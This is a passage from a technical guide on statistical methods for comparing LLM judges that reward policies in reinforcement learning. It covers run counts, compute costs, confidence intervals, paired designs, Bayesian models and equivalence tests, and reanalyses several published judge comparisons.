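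A large significant difference from a few runs is therefore weak evidence about the size of the effect. How much to discount it depends on what differences are plausible. If ten earlier judges produced policies within 3 points of one another, a 12-point lead for a new judge's policy is more likely to be largely luck than a real improvement of that size.

### Planning from a pilot

The researcher needs a value for σ before the comparison starts, and often gets it from a pilot, a small set of trial runs. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas and colleagues compare two versions of the control algorithm DDPG. Five runs of each gave standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and the means differed by 1,382 (p = 0.1). They calculated that they needed ten runs of each version, and with ten the difference was 1,633 (p = 0.0037).

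A comparison of judges should avoid two weaknesses in this example. Its power calculation used a one-sided test, which only looks for an advantage in one direction. With a two-sided test, ten runs would give a power of about 70%, and reaching 80% would take 13 runs. The example also used the difference observed in the pilot as its target, and that difference is at least as noisy as the standard deviation. If the pilot overestimates the difference by chance, the comparison will have too few runs.

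A small pilot also tends to understate σ, as three-run estimates do. Colas and colleagues show how this can reduce power. By their one-sided calculation, detecting a difference of 0.9 takes 17 runs per arm when the true σ is 1. If a five-run pilot gives an estimate of 0.6, the same calculation gives seven runs per arm, and the real power with seven is just under 50%. A single arm of five runs will show a standard deviation of 0.6σ or less about one time in six.

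"How Many Random Seeds?" recommends at least 20 pilot runs and a larger final comparison than the power calculation prescribes. This is affordable on simulated robots, but for language models, 20 pilot runs may cost more than the whole planned comparison.

Multiplying the pilot's standard deviation by a safety factor is a precaution that takes less compute. The factors below come from the chi-square distribution and make the resulting estimate at least as large as the true σ in 80% of pilots.

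| Pilot runs in one arm | Multiply the standard deviation by | Effect on the number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.12 | 4.5 times as many |
| 5 | 1.56 | 2.4 times as many |
| 10 | 1.29 | 1.7 times as many |
| 20 | 1.18 | 1.4 times as many |

Suppose a pilot of five runs shows a standard deviation of 3 points and the team wants to detect a difference of 3 points. Using the pilot's standard deviation without adjustment, the team needs 17 runs per arm. With the safety factor, it needs about 40. The team may not be able to do that many runs, but it is better to learn this before starting than from a wide confidence interval afterward.

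Reducing evaluation noise lowers σ. If Li and Shi graded enough answers to reduce their spread from 5 points to the about 4.3 that comes from training, they would need 13 runs per arm instead of 17 to detect a 5-point difference.

### Unequal numbers of runs

The two arms do not need the same number of runs. In general, the standard error of the difference is

√( σ²(A)/n(A) + σ²(B)/n(B) )

If both judges' runs have the same standard deviation σ, three runs of one judge and nine of the other give as precise a comparison as 4.5 runs of each. This matters when a team already has results for its current judge and only wants to train policies with a new one. If the current judge has three runs and the team can't add more, the standard error of the difference can't fall below σ/√3, or 0.58σ, however many runs the new judge gets. It is 0.82σ with three new runs, 0.67σ with nine, and 0.59σ with a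 hundred.

If one judge's runs cost more or vary more, the most precise division of a fixed budget is

n(A)/n(B) = σ(A)/σ(B) × √( c(B)/c(A) )

where c is the cost of a run. The gain is often small. If runs with judge A cost twice as much and the spreads are equal, judge B should get 1.4 times as many runs, but this lowers the variance of the difference by only about 3% compared with equal arms. If judge A's runs cost nine times as much, judge B should get three times as many, and the variance falls by 20%. Unequal spreads are harder to exploit because a pilot measures them so poorly.

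### Adding runs until the result is significant

A team might start with three runs per judge, find a p-value of 0.12, and train three more policies with each judge to see whether the difference holds. If the team stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, its false positive rate is higher than 5%. Each additional test is another chance for the p-value to fall below 0.05 when the judges don't actually differ, and the team stops after a significant result without training more policies that could overturn it.

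For two equally good judges, equal batches of new runs and a known σ, the false positive rates are:

| Number of tests | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

A team that kept adding runs, with no limit, and testing after each one would eventually find a significant difference between any judge and an exact copy of it. Readers can't tell from "15 runs per judge, p = 0.04" whether the team planned 15 runs or stopped there because the result looked good.

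Stopping early is legitimate if the team fixes the rules in advance and makes each test stricter. One simple design has two stages:

1. Train ten policies with each judge and stop if the p-value is below 0.01.
2. Otherwise train ten more with each judge, test all 20 per arm together, and claim a difference only if the p-value is below 0.04.

If the judges are equally good, the first test gives a false positive in 1% of experiments and the second in at most 4%, so the total can't exceed 5%. This holds even with few runs, if the t-test's assumptions are met. Other designs, such as those used in clinical trials, need slightly fewer runs but more calculation.

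If the true difference is one standard deviation, this design has a power of about 85%. It stops after the first stage about 29% of the time, and the average experiment takes 17 runs per arm instead of 20. With a difference of 1.5 standard deviations, it stops early about two thirds of the time. The team may also stop after the first stage if the difference looks too small to matter. This lowers the power somewhat but can't create a false positive, because the team doesn't claim a difference.

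An early stop makes the estimated difference too large on average, because only large observed differences trigger it. A team that needs to know the size of the gain, not only its direction, should complete both stages.

### What the runs cost

Liu and colleagues report the compute used in a comparison involving reasoning judges, which write out an analysis before each score. They trained their policies on 32 A100 processors and ran the judge on another 32. Training for up to 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so a full run used about 64 × 120 = 7,680 processor-hours, half of them for the judge.

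The table applies this cost to a comparison of two reasoning judges. The last column assumes that a single cluster of 64 processors trains the policies one after another.

| Runs per arm | Detectable difference, σ = 2 | Detectable difference, σ = 5 | Processor-hours | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 | 15.4 | 46,080 | 30 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 10.1 | 76,800 | 50 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 153,600 | 100 |
| 17 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 261,120 | 170 |
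| 64 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 983,040 | 640 |

At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, one run costs about $15,000, and the comparison with 17 runs per arm costs about $520,000. A large laboratory could pay this for a judge that it will use in many models, but most academic groups could not.

Training a judge takes much less compute than training a policy. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges on a stronger model's verdicts for two or three epochs, at about 80 processor-hours per epoch. They then used reinforcement learning for 100 to 200 steps, at about 640 processor-hours per 100 steps. This adds up to roughly 800 to 1,500 processor-hours, or 10% to 20% of one policy run. Training a new judge for every policy run to support a claim about a judge recipe would therefore add little compute, not counting what the stronger model needs to produce its verdicts.

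### Cheaper substitutes

If a run costs c, the whole comparison costs 2nc. Putting the basic formula in place of n gives

total cost = 4 × (z_α + z_β)² × cσ²/Δ²

A cheaper kind of run therefore saves money only if it lowers cσ²/Δ². If each run costs a quarter as much but halves the difference between the judges and leaves the spread unchanged, the team needs four times as many runs, so the total cost stays the same.

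A smaller policy takes less compute to train, but the judge still has to score every answer. Suppose a smaller policy cuts the training half of Liu and colleagues' compute by a factor of five and gives answers of the same length. A run then takes about 4,600 processor-hours instead of 7,680, a reduction of only 40%. If the judge were a small reward model, the reduction would be closer to the full factor of five.

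The comparison then estimates which judge is better for the small policy. Razin and colleagues' experiments showed that the better judge for one starting model can be the worse one for another. A larger policy may also learn to exploit a judge in ways that a smaller one doesn't. Small policies are most useful when the team has already checked, with some other judges, that runs with small and large policies rank those judges in the same order. Without that check, even a precise result for a small policy supports conclusions only about small policies.

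Stopping after 300 of 1,200 steps would reduce each run to about 1,900 processor-hours, so four short runs would take as much computing time as one full run. The comparison would then estimate which judge is ahead after 300 steps, and that order can change with longer training. This risk is serious in Liu and colleagues' setting, where some policies got worse late in training while their judge's scores kept rising.

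Because all the policies start from the same weights, the difference between two judges is likely to be small early in training, and the spread between runs also starts small. Whether short runs save compute depends on which grows faster, and a team can find out by evaluating saved checkpoints from a few full runs.

**Best-of-n selection** tests a judge without training a policy. A fixed model writes several answers to each prompt, the judge picks the best one, and a separate evaluator scores the chosen answers. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare three ways of training a judge. They describe training a separate policy with each judge as the strongest test, but they used best-of-n selection instead because training the policies would have required several full runs.

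For each creative-writing prompt, GLM-4.5-Air wrote eight answers. Each judge picked one through a single-elimination tournament that began with random pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared that pick with a reference answer. The three judges' picks beat the reference 55.6%, 61.2% and 63.2% of the time.

Choosing one answer from eight takes seven comparisons, so a test with 250 prompts needs 1,750 comparisons per judge, while a full run in Liu and colleagues' study needed at least 1.2 million scores. This method also has no variation between training runs. Its noise comes from the prompts, the sampled answers and the judge's own randomness.

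That noise can still be large. If the test has 250 prompts, the three published rates correspond to 158, 153 and 139 wins, so the best judge would lead the second by five prompts and the third by 19. All three judges faced the same prompts, so the significance of each lead depends on how many prompts had different outcomes for the two judges being compared. By a simple paired test, the lead of five would be significant only if there were at most six such prompts, which is implausible for judges that choose among eight answers. The lead of 19 would be significant with up to 93 such prompts. Hong and colleagues' table gives no intervals, so the lead over the third judge is plausible but uncertain, and there is little evidence that the best judge is better than the second.

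Best-of-n selection tests whether a judge can recognise good answers from a fixed model. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their tournament omits policy updates. In training, the policy moves toward whatever the judge rewards, so the judge soon has to score answers unlike those of the starting model. Picking the best of eight answers corresponds to a KL divergence of at most ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2, so it does little to expose a judge's weaknesses. The tournament also uses only the judge's choice of winner, whereas GRPO uses the whole group's scores.

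Hong and colleagues' answers came from a different model than the one a team would train in practice, but using the intended policy would not fully solve the problem. Malik and colleagues' Llama-based judges did best at this kind of selection but trained worse policies than most of the others, so a team that relied on selection results would have chosen one of the worse judges for training. The method can reveal a judge that fails to recognise good answers at all, but testing a claim about trained policies still requires training runs.

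## Confidence intervals and tests with few runs

Once the runs are finished, the researcher has two short lists of scores and has to work out what they show about the judges. Welch's t interval, the permutation test and the bootstrap are the usual methods. They nearly always agree on large samples, but with five runs per judge they can disagree about the same data. These scores are invented:

| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
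|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60, 62, 63, 66, 69 | 64 | 3.5 |
| Judge B | 57, 59, 60, 61, 63 | 60 | 2.2 |

### Three analyses of the same ten runs

Welch's method compares the 4-point difference with its standard error, without assuming that both judges' runs vary equally. The variances of the two arms are 12.5 and 5, so the standard error is

√(12.5/5 + 5/5) = 1.87

The method also needs the degrees of freedom, which determine how much to widen the interval because the researcher has only estimated the spreads:

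(12.5/5 + 5/5)² / ( (12.5/5)²/4 + (5/5)²/4 ) = 6.8

With 6.8 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval extends 2.38 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from −0.5 to +8.5 points. The p-value is 0.07. SciPy's t-test function assumes equal variances unless the user sets `equal_var=False`.

Welch's method assumes that the runs are independent and that each arm's scores are roughly normally distributed. Five runs are too few to check the second assumption. In the earlier example, a fifth of judge A's runs collapse, so about half of experiments with three runs per judge contain no collapse. In those experiments, judge A appears 4 points better, although it is worse on average. If ordinary variation adds a standard deviation of 1 point, Welch's test on those experiments will typically favour judge A with a p-value of about 0.01.

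A permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the choice of judge made no difference, any five of the ten scores could equally well have belonged to judge A. For each of the 252 ways to choose five scores from ten, the researcher calculates the difference between the mean of those five and the mean of the other five. The p-value is the fraction of these differences that are at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. Here it is 22/252, or 0.087.

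Ten of those 22 differences are exactly 4 points, including the observed one. A program that counted only larger differences would report 12/252, or 0.048, and the result would wrongly appear significant.

The permutation test assumes that under the null hypothesis the two arms have the same distribution, not just the same mean. If two judges train equally good policies on average but one does so less consistently, relabelling the scores no longer gives exactly the spread of differences expected by chance. The error is usually small when both arms have the same number of runs.

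The bootstrap treats the observed scores as a stand-in for all the scores that the judge could produce:

1. Draw five scores from judge A's list, putting each one back before the next draw, and do the same for judge B.
2. Calculate the difference between the two means.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

For these data the bootstrap interval is roughly 0.8 to 7.3. It excludes zero, so a researcher who used only this method would claim a significant difference that the other two methods do not support.

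The bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. Resampling five scores is equivalent to computing the variance with a divisor of five instead of four, which makes the standard error about 11% too small. The bootstrap also ignores the uncertainty in that standard error, which Welch's method accounts for through its degrees of freedom. For normally distributed scores, these two faults together produce false positives in about 18% of comparisons with three runs per arm, 12% with five and 8% with ten. The bootstrap also can't draw a score that never occurred, so its interval doesn't account for the risk of a collapse if none of the five runs collapsed.

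### Error rates in simulations

In 2019, Colas and colleagues used simulations to compare these methods and the Mann-Whitney test on normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions. The Mann-Whitney test ranks all runs from worst to best and compares the two arms' ranks. The table shows how often each test detected a true difference of one standard deviation between normally distributed scores.

| Runs per arm | Welch | Mann-Whitney | Permutation | Bootstrap |
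|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 0% | 25% | 41% |
| 5 | 27% | 21% | 30% | 46% |
| 10 | 55% | 51% | 56% | 65% |
| 20 | 86% | 86% | 87% | 89% |

The bootstrap looks best with few runs only because it also reports differences that don't exist. Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs per arm. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, they saw the same problem in real data when they repeatedly drew two groups of five runs from 42 runs of one control algorithm. The bootstrap reported a difference in about 10% of cases, while the rate for Welch's test was only slightly above its nominal 5%.

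The 2019 simulations also led to a warning against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, but the warning probably applies only to the implementation they used. With three runs per arm, the observed split and the same split with the arms swapped make up 10% of all relabellings, so a correct test can never be significant at the 5% level. The simulated test was still significant in a quarter of cases, most likely because its code left out ties. A correct permutation test keeps the false positive rate at or below the nominal level with any number of runs, provided the arms have the same distribution when there is no effect.

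Welch's test did best overall, but its false positive rate was about 10% when at least one distribution was skewed, and more runs did not reduce it. The rate was also slightly too high with two-peaked distributions and fewer than ten runs. Colas and colleagues therefore suggest a significance threshold of 0.01 when the shape of the distribution is uncertain. The Mann-Whitney test, which many textbooks recommend for data that are not normal, did worse when the two arms had different shapes. When one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, its false positive rate rose with the number of runs. Comparing a judge whose runs sometimes collapse with one whose runs never do could produce that combination.

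For two judges with five to ten runs each, the Welch interval is the most useful main result to report because it gives the size of the difference in points. A permutation test is a good check on it. If the interval and the test clearly disagree, the conclusion depends on the shape of the distribution, and the researcher should say so.

### What exact tests can't show

A permutation test that uses every relabelling is exact, but the number of relabellings limits how small its p-value can be. With three runs per arm, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. Even if all of judge A's runs score 90 and all of judge B's score 10, two of the 20 produce a difference that large, so the p-value is 0.10. So a two-sided permutation test can't be significant at the 5% level with this design. The same limit explains the zero for the Mann-Whitney test in the table.

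With four runs per arm, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The next smallest is 4/70, or 0.057, so the result is significant at the 0.05 level only if every run of one judge beats every run of the other. With five runs per arm, the minimum is 0.008. A researcher who chose the direction before the experiment could use a one-sided test, which has a minimum of exactly 0.05 with three runs per arm.

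A significant two-sided result from three runs per judge always relies on an assumption about the distribution, usually that it is normal. Assuming normality can be reasonable if many earlier runs of the same training procedure looked normal, but the three runs provide almost no evidence for it.

### Paired runs

In a paired design, each run with judge A has a partner with judge B that shares its seed, data order or starting model. The researcher subtracts one score from the other in each pair and analyses the differences. If single runs have variance σ² in both arms and the scores of partners have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean difference over n pairs is

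2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

A correlation of 0.5 between paired runs halves the variance of the estimated difference, as much as doubling the number of runs would. If the correlation is zero, pairing doesn't reduce the variance and makes the interval wider on average, because n pairs provide only n − 1 degrees of freedom, while two separate arms provide 2n − 2. With three runs per arm, pairing raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.78 to 4.30. Pairing narrows the average interval only if the correlation is above about 0.5 with three pairs, 0.3 with five and 0.1 with ten.

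A shared seed may produce much less correlation than that. It can give both policies the same prompts and initial adapter weights, but the two judges reward different answers. Once the policies' token probabilities differ, the same random numbers select different tokens, and the runs diverge. If the experiment includes several starting models, sharing a starting model probably produces a stronger correlation than sharing a seed, because a strong starting model tends to improve the results with both judges.

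Three pairs are far too few to measure the correlation. If the true correlation is zero and the scores are normally distributed, the estimate from three pairs is more likely to be near +1 or −1 than near zero. In about 36% of such experiments, it will be above 0.84 or below −0.84.

In the exact test for paired runs, the researcher tries all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for the n differences, because each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative if the judges are equally good. With three pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. It is 0.063 with five pairs and 0.031 with six, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six pairs.

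Two comparisons of training methods show how much the choice of analysis can matter. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyLong*, compared two ways of selecting texts to train a model with 3 billion parameters to handle long documents. Both used ordinary next-word prediction, not reinforcement learning. The scores are averages on RULER, a benchmark for long texts:

| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
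|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyLong | 76.67 | 76.60 | 76.65 | 76.64 |
| EntropyLong | 74.93 | 75.15 | 74.84 | 74.97 |
| Difference | 1.74 | 1.45 | 1.81 | 1.67 |

The three differences have a standard deviation of 0.19 and a standard error of 0.11. Jia and colleagues' paired t-test gives t = 15.1 with two degrees of freedom, a p-value of about 0.004 and a 95% interval from 1.19 to 2.14. A sign-flip test on the same data gives a p-value of 0.25, the lowest possible with three differences.

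The correlation between partners in this table is −0.84, so there is no sign that pairing helped. Welch's interval for the same six runs, treated as separate arms, is slightly narrower, from about 1.3 to 2.0. The exact figure of 0.004 depends on the differences being normally distributed, which can't be confirmed from only three. But the worst PolicyLong run beats the best EntropyLong run by 1.45 points, nine times the larger of the two arms' standard deviations. Ordinary seed variation is very unlikely to produce a gap this large, so PolicyLong's advantage on this benchmark and model is convincing despite the sign-flip result.

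In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the evidence for Cue-GRPO over ordinary GRPO is weaker and depends on the measure. At pass@1, only seed 42, the main experiment's seed, showed a gain. The three differences of −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 percentage points give a paired 95% interval from −1.8 to +2.1. Because the score is about 8%, that interval includes both a clear gain and a clear loss.

At pass@256, the differences are +3.4, +4.4 and +2.3. The paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.03 and an interval from 0.8 to 6.0, while Welch's unpaired interval goes from −3.2 to +9.9. The sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.25, as it always does when three differences have the same sign. Pairing changes the result because the paired runs' scores have a correlation of +0.97. At pass@1, the same six policies have a correlation of almost −1. Neither correlation is reliable with only three pairs, and a researcher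 who decided whether to pair after seeing them could choose the more convenient answer. Pairing is valid if the runs really share a seed, but the analysis plan should specify it in advance.

Pass@256 is also only one of eight sampling budgets in that study. The area under the curve, which summarizes all eight, improved by 1.9, 2.9 and 0.6 points, with a paired interval from −1.0 to +4.6. A gain at high budgets is plausible, but three pairs are too few to confirm it.

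Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, are more cautious about similar data. They compared a modified GRPO with the original at two model sizes, using three paired seeds at each size. Average accuracy rose by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for the smaller model and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points for the larger one. Paired t-tests would give p-values of about 0.002 and 0.005, but Fu and colleagues describe the seeds as support for repeatability and make no strong claim of significance. A sign-flip test on all six pairs together, which does not assume normality, would give a p-value of 0.031 for the null hypothesis that the change has no effect at either size.

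### Resampling runs and prompts

All the intervals so far use one score per run, so if the policies share their test prompts, the intervals account for variation between runs but not between prompts. A two-level bootstrap accounts for both by resampling runs and prompts separately. In each round, the researcher draws runs with replacement within each arm, then draws one set of prompts with replacement and uses it for every drawn run. Drawing a separate set for each run would treat the shared prompts' difficulty as independent noise. If each policy had its own prompts, the researcher should draw prompts separately for each run. For a claim about judge recipes, the researcher draws judges first and then runs within each judge.

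Resampling only the prompts tests for a difference between particular trained policies rather than between training methods. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* includes a sign test on 90 competition problems. With seed 42, the Cue-GRPO policy produced more correct answers than the GRPO policy on 29 problems and fewer on 15, with 46 ties (p = 0.049). Fu and colleagues resampled 441 problems and found that their method's policy used more distinct solution strategies, 2.68 per problem against 2.31 (p < 0.0001). This small p-value reflects the number of problems, not the number of training runs.

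The two-level bootstrap still underestimates the variance between runs when there are few runs. The estimate is 20% too small with five runs per arm and a third too small with three. With one run per judge, it is zero because every draw selects the same run. Although the result looks like a two-level interval, it then contains only variation between prompts.

With few runs, starting from Welch's standard error and adding the missing prompt term is safer. In the invented data, the squared standard error is 3.5. If the part of the item variance that favours one arm is 200, as in the earlier example, and there are 500 shared prompts, the extra term is 2 × 200/500 = 0.8. Adding it raises the standard error from 1.87 to √4.3, or 2.07, and widens the interval from about ±4.5 points to ±4.9.

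### A hierarchical Bayesian model

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before the experiment. The result, called the posterior, can be used to calculate the probability that judge A trains better policies than judge B, which a p-value does not give.

A hierarchical model describes each graded answer through the levels that influenced it. For right-or-wrong answers it could be

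log-odds(correct) = arm + run + prompt + arm × prompt

The model treats the run effects, prompt effects and interactions as draws from normal distributions and estimates the spread of each. This accounts for the grouping of answers by run. The model also handles missing answers and unequal numbers of runs without special formulas.

With few runs, the prior can influence the answer as much as the data do. Suppose the prior for the difference between the judges is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of p, and treat the standard error of 1.87 from the invented data as exact. The posterior mean is then the observed 4 points multiplied by p²/(p² + 1.87²).

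| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Probability that judge A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.9 | −0.8 to 2.6 | 84% |
| 2 points | 2.1 | −0.5 to 4.8 | 94% |
| 10 points | 3.9 | 0.3 to 7.5 | 98% |

The first prior suits a researcher who has seen many judges produce policies within a point or two of one another. Under the last prior, a 10-point difference is unremarkable. If most judges differ by only a point or two, this prior leads to the same exaggerated estimates that small studies usually produce, even though it may look neutral.

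The prior for the run-to-run standard deviation matters too, and it can be very useful. Suppose that three runs per arm happen to have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points in both arms. An ordinary t interval extends just 0.45 points to each side of the difference. If earlier experiments suggest a standard deviation of about 1 point and the researcher gives them the weight of four degrees of freedom, the same as the new data, the combined estimate is

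√( (4 × 0.2² + 4 × 1²) / 8 ) = 0.72

and the interval extends about 1.4 points to each side. This is a sensible correction if the earlier runs used a similar model, training procedure and evaluator. Otherwise it just replaces a poor estimate with an irrelevant one. The researcher should choose the priors before seeing the scores and publish the results for at least one reasonable alternative.

### Showing that two judges are equivalent

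A team may hope to find no difference between two judges, for example so that it can replace an expensive one with a cheap one. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't justify the replacement, because the data may also be compatible with a large drop in performance.

When the difference between two systems is small relative to the variation in their results, that alone can't establish that they perform equally well, because more variable results would make any given difference look smaller. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from another field. It presents a system in which a language model writes programs that predict how a partly hidden environment behaves, and compares it with an earlier system that learns with access to the hidden information. On a set of grid-navigation tasks, the apparent differences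 were small relative to the variation across environments and seeds, and Six and colleagues interpret this as evidence that their system can match the earlier one.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the judges differ by a meaningful amount, and the team needs evidence to reject it. The team first sets a margin, the largest difference it would accept as unimportant. It then tests two null hypotheses, that the new judge is worse by at least the margin and that it is better by at least the margin. If it can reject both at the 5% level, it may claim that the judges are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin in both directions. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided.

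Suppose the team sets a margin of 3 points and trains five policies with each judge. The cheap judge's policies score 0.5 points lower on average, and the standard deviation is 1.5 points in each group. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/5), or 0.95. The observed loss is 2.5 points away from a 3-point loss, which gives t = 2.5/0.95 = 2.6 and p = 0.015. It is 3.5 points away from a 3-point gain, which gives t = 3.7 and p = 0.003. The team can reject both the hypothesis that the loss is at least 3 points and the hypothesis that the gain is at least 3 points. The 90% interval for the loss, from −1.3 to +2.3, lies inside the margin.

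If the standard deviation were 3 points and everything else stayed the same, the 90% interval would go from −3.0 to +4.0. The ordinary test would still find no significant difference, but now using the cheap judge might lower the score by 4 points. These data would establish neither a difference nor equivalence. With this standard deviation and a margin of 3 points, the team would need about 18 runs per arm for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence if the two judges were truly equal.

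A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With a hundred runs per arm, a standard deviation of 3 points and an observed difference of 1 point, the 95% interval goes from about 0.2 to 1.8. The interval excludes zero, so one judge is better, but the two are still equivalent if differences under 3 points don't matter.

The team should base the margin on the decision it faces, for example on how much quality it would give up for the money it saves. It should not base the margin on the spread between runs, because noisier training would then make equivalence easier to claim. It also has to fix the margin before the runs, since anyone can find a margin that contains an interval they have already seen. If the team doesn't mind the cheap judge being better, it needs only the test that rules out a loss larger than the margin, called a non-inferiority test.

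### Reading error bars

Checking whether the error bars of two arms overlap isn't a valid test of the difference between them, though readers often use it as one. How far it misleads depends on what the bars show. If each arm has five runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, an ordinary t-test is significant at the 5% level when the means differ by at least 4.4 points.

| What the bars show | Length on each side | Bars stop overlapping at a difference of |
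|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.7 | 7.4 |

The standard error bars are clearly separate at a difference of 3.5 points, which is not significant, and the confidence intervals overlap at 6.5 points, which is. Requiring the intervals to be separate is too strict because it adds the uncertainties of the two arms, while the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is nearly always significant at the 5% level, but it can still be a false positive. Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five runs of identical code and found little overlap between their 95% intervals.

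A "±" in a table or plot needs to be labeled as a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval. The label should also give the number of runs and state what varied, because a standard error over 500 test prompts can look exactly like one over five training runs. Six and colleagues state in the caption of their main results that the bars are 95% confidence intervals, and Jia and colleagues label their column as a standard deviation and print all six scores. Colas and colleagues recommend plotting every learning curve along with the mean or median when there are fewer than about ten runs.

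Separate error bars for each arm are even less useful when runs are paired, because they leave out the correlation within each pair. At pass@256, for example, the 95% intervals of Cue-GRPO and GRPO overlap almost completely, while the paired interval for their difference excludes zero. The clearest plot for comparing two judges shows the difference between them, with its confidence interval and a point for each pair.

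## What published judge comparisons support

The number of runs is a poor guide to what a published judge comparison supports, because a study with one run per judge can be convincing and one with repeat runs can leave its main claim open. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues kept the training procedure fixed and changed only the judge or its prompt. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained one policy with reward models of different sizes. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of calculating rewards without labelled answers. None of these studies reports five or more runs per arm.

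| Study | What differs between arms | Runs per arm | Evaluator | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Form of the verdict, use of a written critique, number of criteria per call | "Repeated runs", number not given | GPT-OSS-120B | Grades beat true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 results; giving the verdict before the critique is best in 12 of 16 |
| Liu and colleagues | Judges with and without written reasoning, in several sizes | Apparently 1 | GPT-OSS-120B | The evaluator's scores end high with reasoning judges and collapse with the others |
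| Wang and colleagues | Reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters | Apparently 1 | Benchmarks, including AIME 2025 | The largest reward model leads the smallest by around 3 points on AIME 2025 |
| Ong and colleagues | Method of calculating the reward | 3 | Four benchmarks of social understanding | Their method leads the best alternative by 1.2 to 18.9 points |

### Intervals when the number of runs is missing

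Zhang and colleagues report a mean and standard deviation for every result in their main training experiments, which use the two small policies. They mention a "default-seed" run, which suggests that they trained with several seeds, but they don't say how many. The table therefore gives Welch intervals for two plausible counts, three and five runs per arm, with scores converted to points out of 100. RaR-Science is a set of 500 held-out science questions, and ResearchQA contains scholarly questions from 75 academic fields.

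| Test set, policy and judge | True or false | Grades | Difference | 95% interval, 3 runs | 95% interval, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 40.0 ± 7.1 | +2.9 | −13.1 to +18.9 | −5.8 to +11.6 |
| RaR-Science, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B | 30.2 ± 0.3 | 33.3 ± 1.9 | +3.1 | −1.5 to +7.7 | +0.8 to +5.4 |
| RaR-Science, Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-OSS-20B | 33.4 ± 0.6 | 34.9 ± 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 to +2.8 | +0.7 to +2.3 |
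| ResearchQA, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B | 55.7 ± 0.7 | 58.9 ± 1.4 | +3.2 | +0.3 to +6.1 | +1.5 to +4.9 |
| RaR-Science, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.6 ± 0.5 | 50.5 ± 0.2 | −1.1 | −2.2 to 0.0 | −1.7 to −0.5 |

Three of these differences are close to 3 points, but the evidence for them varies widely in strength. The 3.2-point lead is significant with either number of runs, the 3.1-point lead only with five, and the 2.9-point lead with neither.

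The standard deviation of 7.1 in the first row is several times larger than most others in the study, so one run probably scored far from the rest. If there were three runs and two of them agreed, the scores were either about 44, 44 and 32 or about 36, 36 and 48. In the first case, training with grades usually scores about 7 points above the true-or-false average of 37.1 but sometimes falls below it. In the second, it usually scores about a point below that average, and the one high score was luck. The paper doesn't include the individual scores, which would show which case is right.

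Of the 16 results, about three have intervals that exclude zero if each arm had three runs, and five do if each arm had five runs. Chance alone would produce 0.8 such intervals on average. The form of the verdict therefore probably matters in some of these experiments, but not always in the same direction, since one significant difference favours true-or-false verdicts.

### Counting wins over related results

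Grades had the higher mean in 10 of the 16 results. If each result were an independent coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur 45% of the time, so the count alone is no evidence for grades.

The 16 results are not independent either. They come from eight settings, which combine two policies, two judge models and two subjects. In each setting, Zhang and colleagues scored the same trained policies on two test sets. A medical policy that happens to turn out well is likely to do well on both medical tests. In six of the eight settings, the two tests favour the same form of verdict.

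Counting related results separately exaggerates the evidence. If the two tests always agreed, 12 wins out of 16 would amount to 6 out of 8, and the p-value of a two-sided sign test would be 0.29 instead of 0.08.

A better analysis averages the two differences in each setting and treats the eight averages as the data. It can be done without knowing the number of runs, because the variation among the eight averages already includes the noise from training. It also uses the size of each difference, which a count of wins ignores. The table shows the results for four comparisons, each given as the advantage of the first option over the second.

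| Comparison | Results won | Settings won | Average advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades or true-or-false verdicts | 10 of 16 | 5 of 8 | 0.7 | −0.4 to 1.8 |
| Verdict before critique or after it | 12 of 16, with 2 ties | 7 of 8 | 0.9 | −0.3 to 2.2 |
| Verdict before critique or no critique | 12 of 16, with 1 tie | 8 of 8 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| One criterion per call or all at once | 10 of 16 | 7 of 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.4 |

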